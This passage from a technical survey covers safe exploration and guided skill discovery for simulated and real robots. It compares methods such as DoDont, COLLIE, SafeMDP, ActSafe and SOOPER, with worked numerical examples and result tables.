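| Keep out of the left half | moving right; moving left | covered the right half and avoided the left | went everywhere | did best |
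| Avoid flips and rolls | running; flipping or rolling | ran, with less flipping and rolling than METRA | flipped and rolled | did poorly with the cheetah |

In the kitchen, where the "do" examples came from a large existing dataset, DoDont completed more of the six tasks than METRA did. Two other methods, SMERL and DGPO, used the network's score as a task reward and added a reward for distinguishable skills. Robots trained with these methods mostly stood still in the running and flipping tests.

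A hand-written score works well when the rule is as simple as "stay on the right". It works less well for preventing flips, because a running cheetah sometimes tips far enough to trigger the flip penalty, so the penalty also discourages running.

One video of each kind was enough for the four-legged robot to learn to run, including in directions the video did not show. The "don't" videos still mattered, because the robot took much longer to learn the desired behaviour when Kim and colleagues raised every score below 0.5 to 0.5.

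They measured flipping with a reward function and did not count how often it happened. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* reports a rate from a harder version of the test, in which the agent saw only images. In that test, DoDont's cheetah flipped in more than 35% of episodes, about half METRA's rate.

Multiplying by the score, like restricting which differences count, can remove the reward for a dangerous area but can't penalize entering it, and better videos would not fix this weakness either. Suppose a robot has 100 steps to travel as far east as it can, and a hazard three steps wide lies in its way. Even if the network scores the hazard perfectly, driving through earns 97 while a detour that takes five extra steps earns 95, so the robot drives through.

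In a closed room the effect can be worse. Suppose the robot goes ten steps east over safe ground and ten steps back west through a hazard. METRA alone gives this lap a total reward of zero because the movements cancel out. With a score of 1 on safe ground and 0 in the hazard, the robot loses no reward by returning through the hazard, so each lap earns 10.

Kim and colleagues tried adding the score to the reward instead of multiplying the reward by it, and the agent was worse at keeping to the safe half. But the added score was never negative, so the agent gained reward for standing still in a safe place and lost none for being in a dangerous one. The experiment therefore did not test a real penalty.

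### Comparing pairs of behaviours

In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, people judge the agent's own behaviour while it trains. The agent first practises with only a distance-maximising reward, so that there is something to compare. A person then sees two short recordings and picks the better one. From many such choices, the method fits a reward function r̂ that predicts

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

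where R₁ and R₂ are the totals of r̂ over the two recordings. If the totals are 3 and 1, the model expects people to pick the first recording 88% of the time. The agent's full reward is

r = α · r̂ + distance reward

The weight α determines how much diversity the agent gives up to please people. Suppose crossing a hazard adds 3 to the distance reward and subtracts 10 from r̂. With α = 0.2, the value in the main experiments, the agent still gains 1 by crossing. Crossing has no net benefit once α reaches 0.3. A second version of the method trains one policy with several values of α between 0 and 1, so that an operator can choose α after training. This policy also worked for values between those used in training, but not for values outside that range.

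The researchers warn that a negative α can produce skills contrary to human values, and recommend keeping it positive. With α = −0.2, crossing the hazard in the example above earns 5 instead of 1. A model of what people dislike can therefore lead an agent to seek those things out if α has the wrong sign.

The first test of the method used a point moving around a flat room with four hazards. After learning skills, the agent trained a second policy to reach random goals by combining those skills. This policy received no information about the hazards.

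| How the skills were learned | Reached the goal | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Distance reward alone | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| Distance reward plus comparisons | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Comparisons first, diversity second | 68.9% | 3.9 |

The comparisons cut the cost by 44% with almost no loss of usefulness, but the agent still entered the hazards. The agent that prioritized people's preferences was safer but much less capable.

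The hazard-room test used five simulated robots, ranging from a simple point to a four-legged ant. With the distance reward alone, the point and the race car covered a wide area but often entered hazards, and comparisons gave a better balance. The other three robots moved so little under the distance reward alone that they rarely entered hazards. Their guided versions depended mostly on r̂, which also rewarded travelling far, so their results are weaker evidence that comparisons can restrain an agent that explores well.

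In the pushing test, every robot moved a box over more of the room when guided than when unguided. The stated preference was for the box to travel as far as possible, and it did not rule out hitting the box hard. The test therefore shows that comparisons can direct an agent towards useful behaviour, but not that they make it safer.

In most of these experiments, a formula made the comparisons instead of a person. It made 1,280 in the flat room and 2,800 in the robot tests. With only 40 comparisons, the guided agent followed the preferences no better than the unguided one. The researchers also compared 1,400 pairs themselves, which took an hour, and trained a model on their answers before skill training began. The results were similar to those with the formula. But the researchers were experts in the method and were judging drawings of a path on a flat floor, which is much easier than judging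 whether a gait will wear out a gearbox.

### Labelling one behaviour at a time

People can use comparisons to rank behaviours, but not to mark one as unacceptable. A person comparing two recordings has to prefer one even if the robot falls in both. If the recordings are equally long, adding the same constant to every value of the learned reward r̂ also leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

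Comparisons also become inefficient when people want several kinds of skill. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) instead ask people to label recordings with what they see, such as "running", or as irrelevant. Suppose half of all recordings are irrelevant and the rest are evenly divided among the kinds people want. A label then has a 50% chance of being informative about some wanted kind, however many there are. By the paper's formula, a comparison meant to teach one particular kind has an 11% chance of being informative with four kinds and a 3% chance with sixteen.

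A model learns to predict the labels, and each skill gets a reward for resembling the kind assigned to it, as well as for exploration and diversity. In a flat room where people wanted the agent to visit up to sixteen different sectors, labels led to much more even coverage than comparisons did.

This method finds meaningful skills, but they may not be safe. Backflips count as relevant in its tests, whereas Kim and colleagues put flips among their "don'ts". The label "irrelevant" also covers both standing idle and crashing. People would need a separate label for harm to keep a robot out of danger.

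In *COLLIE* (2026), people label recordings of 20 steps as bad, neutral or good, and the method applies each label to every state in the recording. It needs only 40 labelled recordings for most tasks and 100 when the agent takes images as input. COLLIE uses METRA's map φ, which places successive states close together, and assumes that states close together on the map are about equally desirable, so it doesn't train an extra network on the labels.

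To score a new state, COLLIE finds its distance on the map to the nearest bad, neutral and good example. Each example gets a weight proportional to exp(−distance), and the score w is the weighted average of 0 for bad, 1 for neutral and 2 for good. If the distances are 1, 3 and 4, the weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and w is about 0.20. COLLIE then multiplies the agent's distance reward by w.

The researchers compared DoDont with METRA alone and with a version of DoDont that learned from labels collected during training instead of from expert videos. The table gives the percentage of visited map cells that were safe.

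| Test | METRA | DoDont with online labels | COLLIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: stay in the northern sector | 20.4% | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| Ant: stay inside a circle | 23.9% | 36.7% | 80.9% |
| Ant: avoid four holes | 74.7% | 83.2% | 90.6% |
| Half-cheetah: stay on the right | 48.0% | 86.7% | 98.7% |
| Four-legged robot, from images: stay in the northern sector | 21.1% | 76.0% | 87.6% |
| Humanoid, from images: avoid four holes | 82.3% | 84.2% | 90.5% |

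COLLIE did best in all six tests, most clearly where the safe area had a curved boundary. But these figures are based on which places were visited, not how much time was spent there. In a test of avoiding flips, METRA's half-cheetah scored 89% on the same measure, although *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* reports that the half-cheetah rolls more than half the time under METRA.

Using a correct score did not guarantee safety either. In a test with a car and scattered hazards, the researchers replaced the learned score with a correct, hand-written one, but only 37% of the cells the car visited were safe, compared with 28% for METRA. This may be partly because the multiplier does not penalise entering a hazard.

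### Judgements in unfamiliar states

The image-only cheetah, which flipped in more than 35% of episodes, is the clearest evidence of a learned judgement failing. DoDont's network had classified over 97% of its training examples correctly, but it relied on the colour of the floor instead of the cheetah's posture. The floor in this simulation changes colour from place to place so that the agent can tell where it is. When the agent later flipped in ways the videos did not show, the network scored those flips as "do".

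Kim and colleagues had foreseen this problem. In their own flipping test, they gave the network images with a plain floor and gave the agent its position and joint angles directly, so the later result is not a failed replication. It shows that high accuracy on the examples does not guarantee accuracy on the behaviour the agent later finds.

Much depends on the network's accuracy on states outside the examples. Suppose the agent can reach 1,000 unfamiliar states, 100 of them harmful, and divides its time evenly among those the network approves.

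| Accuracy in unfamiliar states | Harmless states approved | Harmful states approved | Share of time in harmful states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 873 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 70% | 630 | 30 | 4.5% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 10% |

At 50%, the agent spends as much time in harmful states as it would with no network. A distance-maximising agent can do much worse than the figures in the table, because it doesn't spread its time evenly. If one of the three errors in the first row is the fastest way of rolling, the agent has a reason to roll that way all the time.

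DoDont's network cannot correct such errors because it stays frozen during skill training. COLLIE keeps collecting labels, and it chooses recordings of states far from the states people have already labelled. In the ant's circle test, this scored 330 (safe cells visited minus unsafe ones). Choosing recordings at random scored 41, and choosing states where the model was least certain scored −80. A model can be confidently wrong about a region it has no labels for, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to which states people should label.

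COLLIE's formula has this problem. The score depends only on the differences between the three distances, so distances of 101, 103 and 104 give the same score as 1, 3 and 4. A state far from every example is therefore judged as firmly as one right next to a bad example. The COLLIE paper proves that the method's error rate is at most about twice that of the best possible classifier, but only as the number of labelled states grows without limit. With few labels, results varied widely. In the ant's northern-sector test, cutting the labels from 40 to 10 reduced the average score from 1,333 to 801 and raised the standard deviation across five runs from 129 to 654.

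The assumption that nearby states are equally desirable is least reliable where accidents happen. A robot at the top of a stairwell may be one step from falling, so the map places standing there and falling close together. Labeling the top "good" can then raise the score for falling.

A model trained on broader data may handle unfamiliar states better. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. A person describes a wanted and an unwanted behaviour. The agent receives its usual METRA reward if CLIP matches the current image more closely to the wanted description, and a fraction of that reward otherwise. When that fraction was zero, the cheetah agent that received only images flipped less than with any other method that learned to move around.

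CLIP also makes mistakes, and flips increased when the researchers reversed some of its judgements at random. Stricter scoring did not always help. The four-legged robot hardly left its starting point with a fraction of zero and still flipped in up to 20% of episodes, but with a fraction of 0.1 it explored much further and stopped flipping. When the researchers tried to make the cheetah avoid both flips and the right-hand side, it avoided only the flips.

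Hussonnois and colleagues gave 400 labels themselves in about 20 minutes and disagreed with their simulated labeller 30% of the time. They often accepted paths that ended just outside a target, which the simulated labeller rejected. The agent learned similar skills from both sets of labels. In separate tests, making 10% of the simulated labels wrong had only a small effect, but with more than 50% wrong, the skills were much worse until the agent trained further on a task. COLLIE did about as well with real people as with simulated ones in the circle test, although the people again judged drawings of paths. In both studies, people had been told which kinds of behaviour to look for.

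None of these experiments withheld one kind of hazard from the labels and then measured how often the agent ran into it, which would be the most direct test of judgement in unfamiliar states. All of them took place in simulation, where mistakes can be repeated. COLLIE's "holes" are circles in which every position counts as bad, so the agent can enter one, receive a label and try again. A robot that fell into a real hole might be unable to try again, and so might provide only one example.

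## Exploring only where return is possible

A robot that must not fall even once needs protection from its first step, because it cannot learn from accidents. One approach is to let it visit only states from which it can return. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) turned this idea into a definition in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. Most guarantees for exploration algorithms assume that every mistake can be undone, but Moldovan and Abbeel argue that most physical systems would break before exploring very much.

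### The return condition

In their setting, the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. It has a list of possible worlds, with a probability for each. It explores until someone recalls it at a random time T, and then follows a return policy. An exploration policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy for which

average of P(the agent gets home from state S_T) ≥ δ

The average is over possible worlds and recall times, and the designers choose the safety level δ. With a discount factor of 0.99, the recall comes after about 99 steps on average.

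A single return policy has to work in every possible world. Suppose a room has two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and the robot doesn't know which is which. One exit certainly leads home, but the robot has only a 0.5 chance of taking it.

Safety also depends on the whole policy, so a list of safe states or actions is not enough. If a bridge has a small chance of collapsing each time the robot crosses, a policy that crosses it twice may be safe enough while one that crosses it a hundred times is not.

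### A one-way step

In Moldovan and Abbeel's grid world, each square has a height from 1 to 5, and the robot can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. Suppose the robot has divided its time evenly among nine squares on a ledge of height 3, next to a square of height 1 that it has never entered. With the rarity reward −ln d(s), where d(s) is the share of visits to square s, the robot earns ln 9 ≈ 2.2 for visiting any of the nine familiar squares. If the algorithm assigns the low square a 0.1% share of visits, the robot earns 6.9 for entering it, so it steps down.

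The robot can't climb back from the low square, because the ledge is two levels up. If it plans to step down immediately and stay there, it will get home only if the recall comes before its first move, which has a 1% chance. The return condition therefore forbids this plan at any safety level above 0.01. If the low square were at height 2, its rarity reward would be the same, but the robot could climb out, so the condition would allow the step.

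Now suppose an unseen square joins the low square to a part of the ledge that the robot has not visited. The robot can climb back through the unseen square only if that square's height is 2, which has a one-in-five chance when all heights are equally likely. At δ = 0.9, that chance is too low, so the robot has to stay on the ledge for now. It can drive along the ledge until it sees the square, and then step down if the height is 2.

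A safety level below 1 still permits some one-way steps. In the ten-state example with a trap and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that maximises state entropy is in the trap at one in ten recalls, so a safety level of 0.9 leaves its best policy unchanged. A level of 0.98 cuts the trap's share to 2%, which still gives about half of the possible gain in entropy. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm is stricter than the definition, because it replans after every step and, if the plan mixes several actions, takes the safest. It would therefore keep putting off the step into the trap.

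### A stricter problem that computers can solve

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. They convert 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into the problem of an agent trying to get home. Each puzzle is a list of clauses with three statements each, and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes at least one statement true in every clause. Each clause becomes a stage of the journey with three routes, and a route is open only if its statement is true. The agent doesn't know the values, so it has some chance of getting home only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast general test for safe policies would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

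Replacing the possible worlds with a single average world simplifies the problem but can make a dangerous plan look safe. Suppose the only way home is through a door that is permanently unlocked with probability 0.8 and permanently locked otherwise. In the average world, each push opens the door with probability 0.8, so a robot that keeps pushing is certain to get home eventually, while its actual chance of getting home is only 0.8.

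Moldovan and Abbeel keep the average world but charge for uncertainty. For a move that either always works or never works, the charge per attempt is 2q(1 − q), where q is the probability that it works. Here it is 0.32. The estimated chance v of getting home then satisfies

v = −0.32 + 0.8 + 0.2v

which gives v = 0.6. The estimate is always a lower bound on the real chance, so a plan that passes this test is safe. In this case it doubles the risk of failure, from 0.2 to 0.4, and the algorithm would reject some plans that meet the original condition.

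With this change, the algorithm first finds the return policy with the highest estimated chance of success, and then the best exploration policy that keeps the estimate above δ. Standard methods solve both steps efficiently. The algorithm works with any exploration reward that gives a bonus for particular states or moves.

### Exploring simulated Mars terrain

Safety constraints can make exploration more productive. In random grid worlds of up to 40 × 40 squares, the safe explorer uncovered a larger share of the map than ordinary explorers, which often got stuck early.

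Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover on a real height map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45° but climb only up to 5°, so a crater was easy to enter but hard to leave. The bonus was higher for places from which the rover could measure uncertain heights. Each run lasted 15,000 steps.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty about heights | Planning time per step |
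|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The second column shows the fall in entropy of the rover's height map, not state entropy. The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. The average-world shortcut did no better, even at a nominal level of 0.98. Lowering the level from 0.98 to 0.70 let the rover learn almost five times as much, but allowed up to a 30% chance of failing to return. The rover could not meet a level of 1 on this terrain.

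### Growing a safe set from a known start

The return condition still allows an agent to enter dangerous states that it can leave. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduces an algorithm, SafeMDP, that also requires each state the agent visits to have a safety value above a threshold. The agent does not know these values in advance, but it knows where each action leads and starts in a small set of states that the designers know to be safe.

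The algorithm also needs nearby states to have similar safety values, so that it can judge a state before visiting it. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives each state an estimated value and an error range, along with a limit L on how fast the value can change with distance. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. Mark a state as safe if a state in the current safe set has a lower error bound high enough to guarantee it, given the distance between them.
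2. Add the state to the safe set only if the agent can reach it in one move from the set and get back through states marked as safe.
3. Find the *expanders*, which are states in the set where a good measurement could show that more states are safe.
4. Travel within the set to the expander with the widest error range, measure its safety value, and update the model.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and the safety value changes by at most 1 per metre. If the error range at some spot runs from 2.5 to 4, every place within 2.5 metres is above the threshold. Places between 2.5 and 4 metres away might also be above it, so the spot is an expander. If a measurement narrows the range to between 2.9 and 3.1, the guaranteed distance grows to 2.9 metres, and there is little more to learn there.

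Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds every state it could show to be safe in this way, up to a chosen accuracy. This is a form of coverage, but once the agent has established which states are safe, it has no reason to keep dividing its time among them.

### What full exploration costs

An agent with a task may not need to know every safe state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) extends SafeMDP to agents that also collect a reward they don't know in advance. The agent first expands the safe set, then looks for reward within it.

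To decide when to stop expanding the safe set, the method keeps a second set of states that might turn out to be safe. It assumes the lowest plausible rewards inside the safe set and the highest plausible rewards outside it. If the best plan under these assumptions stays inside the safe set, further expansion isn't worthwhile. A more practical version also considers how likely each outside state is to prove safe. Neither rule makes the agent less safe, but the more practical one gives up the guarantee of near-optimal reward.

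Wachi and Sui tested the methods on a 40 × 30 grid of Mars terrain, where any slope above 25° was unsafe. No method took an unsafe action. The rewards are relative to those of an agent that knew the safety values and rewards from the start.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP, which ignores reward | 0.34 |
| Expand the safe set fully, then seek reward | 0.49 |
| An earlier method that does both together | 0.59 |
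| Expand, with the early stopping rule | 0.78 |
| Expand, with the practical stopping rule | 0.81 |
| Everything known in advance | 1.00 |

The best method lost 19% of the reward because it had to learn what was safe and what was valuable. SafeMDP scored low because it was not designed to collect reward. Its score shows how much a task can suffer while an agent explores for its own sake.

### ActSafe

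SafeMDP needs a finite list of states and known moves, which a robot with continuous joint angles doesn't have. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, removed both requirements by judging whole policies instead of single states. Their algorithm, ActSafe, learns a model of how the world responds to actions, with an error range for each prediction. Its guarantee rests on four main assumptions:

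- The designers have at least one policy that already meets the cost limit.
- The world's responses and the costs change smoothly.
- Random disturbances follow a bell curve.
- The model's error ranges contain the truth with high probability.

Before each episode, ActSafe considers only policies whose expected cost stays within the limit under every model that fits the data so far. Of these, it runs the one expected to pass through the states and actions where the model is most uncertain. The new data narrow the error ranges, which lets more policies qualify. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to pursuing a task reward.

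ActSafe's intrinsic reward is based on uncertainty about the model rather than state entropy. A rarely visited state gives almost no reward if the agent can predict it well, and the reward shrinks everywhere as the model improves. Once the agent can predict what happens in a hazard, it has no further reason to go there, whereas an agent that maximises state entropy in the ten-state example keeps returning. Until then, uncertainty can draw an agent into danger just as rarity can. In the experiments, OPAX, an earlier algorithm that seeks uncertainty without a safety constraint, repeatedly broke the safety limits.

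Under the four assumptions, As and colleagues prove that every policy ActSafe runs meets the cost limit with high probability. They also bound the number of episodes ActSafe needs to find a nearly optimal policy among those it can show to be safe. This bound grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64. The cost limit applies to the expected cost of an episode, so it has the weaknesses of any average cost limit.

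In simulations of a pendulum and of a cart with a pole, ActSafe used Gaussian processes, as in the theory. Over ten episodes it explored widely and incurred no safety penalty. A version that planned with the model's best estimate instead of the worst case was unsafe. ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward.

Larger tests used camera images and neural networks, for which the proof does not strictly hold. In the Safety-Gym navigation tasks, the limit was an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode. On three harder versions, where the agent got little or no reward until it was near its goal, ActSafe exceeded the limit only once.

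These tests don't show that the agent is safe from the first step, however. An untrained network can't give reliable error ranges, so the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. That was less than 5% of the total data, but a robot taking ten steps a second would need more than five and a half hours to collect it. As and colleagues also tried an alternative, training the agent in a simulator for 300,000 steps and then changing the motor strength and floor friction. Without worst-case planning and a cautious optimiser, the agent did not always stay safe after the change.

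### Falling back on a known safe policy

ActSafe explores first and works on its task later, so it may perform badly for a long time. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy that is already safe but too cautious to do the task well. The designers can train this policy in a simulator or on old data. The algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy act until the risk becomes too high and then hands control to the cautious one.

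At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the safe policy. Suppose the budget is 25, the robot has used 10, and there is no discounting. SOOPER allows an action with an estimated future cost of 12, because the total is 22. If the estimate is 16, the total is 26, so the safe policy takes over.

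The new policy trains in a learned model, as URSA's does. A simulated run ends whenever the safe policy would have taken over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the safe policy would go on to collect. The agent therefore learns to avoid a takeover if it can do better on its own. In tests with a cart and a simulated race car, takeovers became rarer as training went on.

SOOPER adds a bonus for model uncertainty to the task reward, so its intrinsic reward isn't state entropy either. Its proofs use assumptions similar to ActSafe's about smoothness, noise and error ranges, and they require the safe policy to meet the cost limit in every world the designers consider possible at the start. Under these assumptions, every episode meets the expected cost limit with high probability. Wendl and colleagues also bound the total reward lost during learning. If the world is simple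 enough to learn quickly, this bound grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

They tested the method on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from the physics the safe policy had trained on. They then trained a real remote-controlled race car to drive past three tyres to a goal, choosing an action 60 times a second. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks and in all five runs with the real car. The car eventually earned roughly twice as much reward as it had with the original policy. In further simulations, the method also stayed within the limit under random disturbances that did not follow a bell curve and were as large as an eighth of the control range.

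| Test | Safety rule | Violations during learning |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP and Wachi and Sui's methods, Mars terrain | never enter a slope above 25° | 0 |
| ActSafe, pendulum | never exceed a set turning speed | 0 |
| ActSafe, three harder navigation tasks | average cost of at most 25 per episode, after the warm-up | 1 |
| SOOPER, five simulated tasks | average cost within each task's budget | 0 |
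| SOOPER, real race car | average cost within budget | 0 |

The last three rows count budget breaches rather than accidents. In the race-car task, how much of the budget touching a tyre uses depends on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle bump uses little and can stay within the budget. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets and limits on particular states as open problems.

### Harmless places left unexplored

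Every method here leaves some harmless states unexplored. SafeMDP can't reach a safe room on the far side of an unsafe strip. It also never enters a basement of harmless rooms if there is no way back up. This matters more if someone will later want the robot to work in those places.

A safety constraint can sometimes speed up learning. In one cart-and-pole task, ActSafe learned to swing the pole up after exploring for a million steps, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. The constraint kept ActSafe in a smaller region, which happened to contain the rewarding states. It would have hindered learning if those states had been outside that region.

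The guarantees also depend on the safety value being as smooth as assumed. At the top of a stairwell, the floor drops several metres over almost no distance, so measurements of floor height on the landing are little help in predicting the height a few centimetres ahead. Turchetta and colleagues say that no method can ensure safety without prior knowledge when the safety value can jump like this. Setting the limit L too low is also dangerous. If the safety value can fall by 2 per metre but the designers assume 1, a lower bound of 2.5 makes everything within 2.5 metres look safe, when safety is guaranteed only within 1.25 metres.

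### What counts as getting back

When the agent can reach every state from every other state, Moldovan and Abbeel's condition allows every policy, even one that keeps returning to a hazard. The condition also protects only what the state description includes. If the state records only the robot's position, the robot can break a vase, return to where it started and still satisfy the condition.

Once the state includes the vase, "home" means the starting position with the vase intact, so a robot that breaks the vase can never get back to it. At a safety level of 1, the condition forbids any action that might break the vase. But if the state is a complete description, the condition also forbids useful changes, such as taping a full box shut. If the state includes the distance the robot has driven, no movement can be undone, and the robot has to stay where it is.

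The designers therefore have to choose which parts of the world must return to their starting condition. Methods based on cost require a similar choice. In one of SOOPER's navigation tasks, for example, the designers assigned a cost to hitting a vase or making one move too fast.
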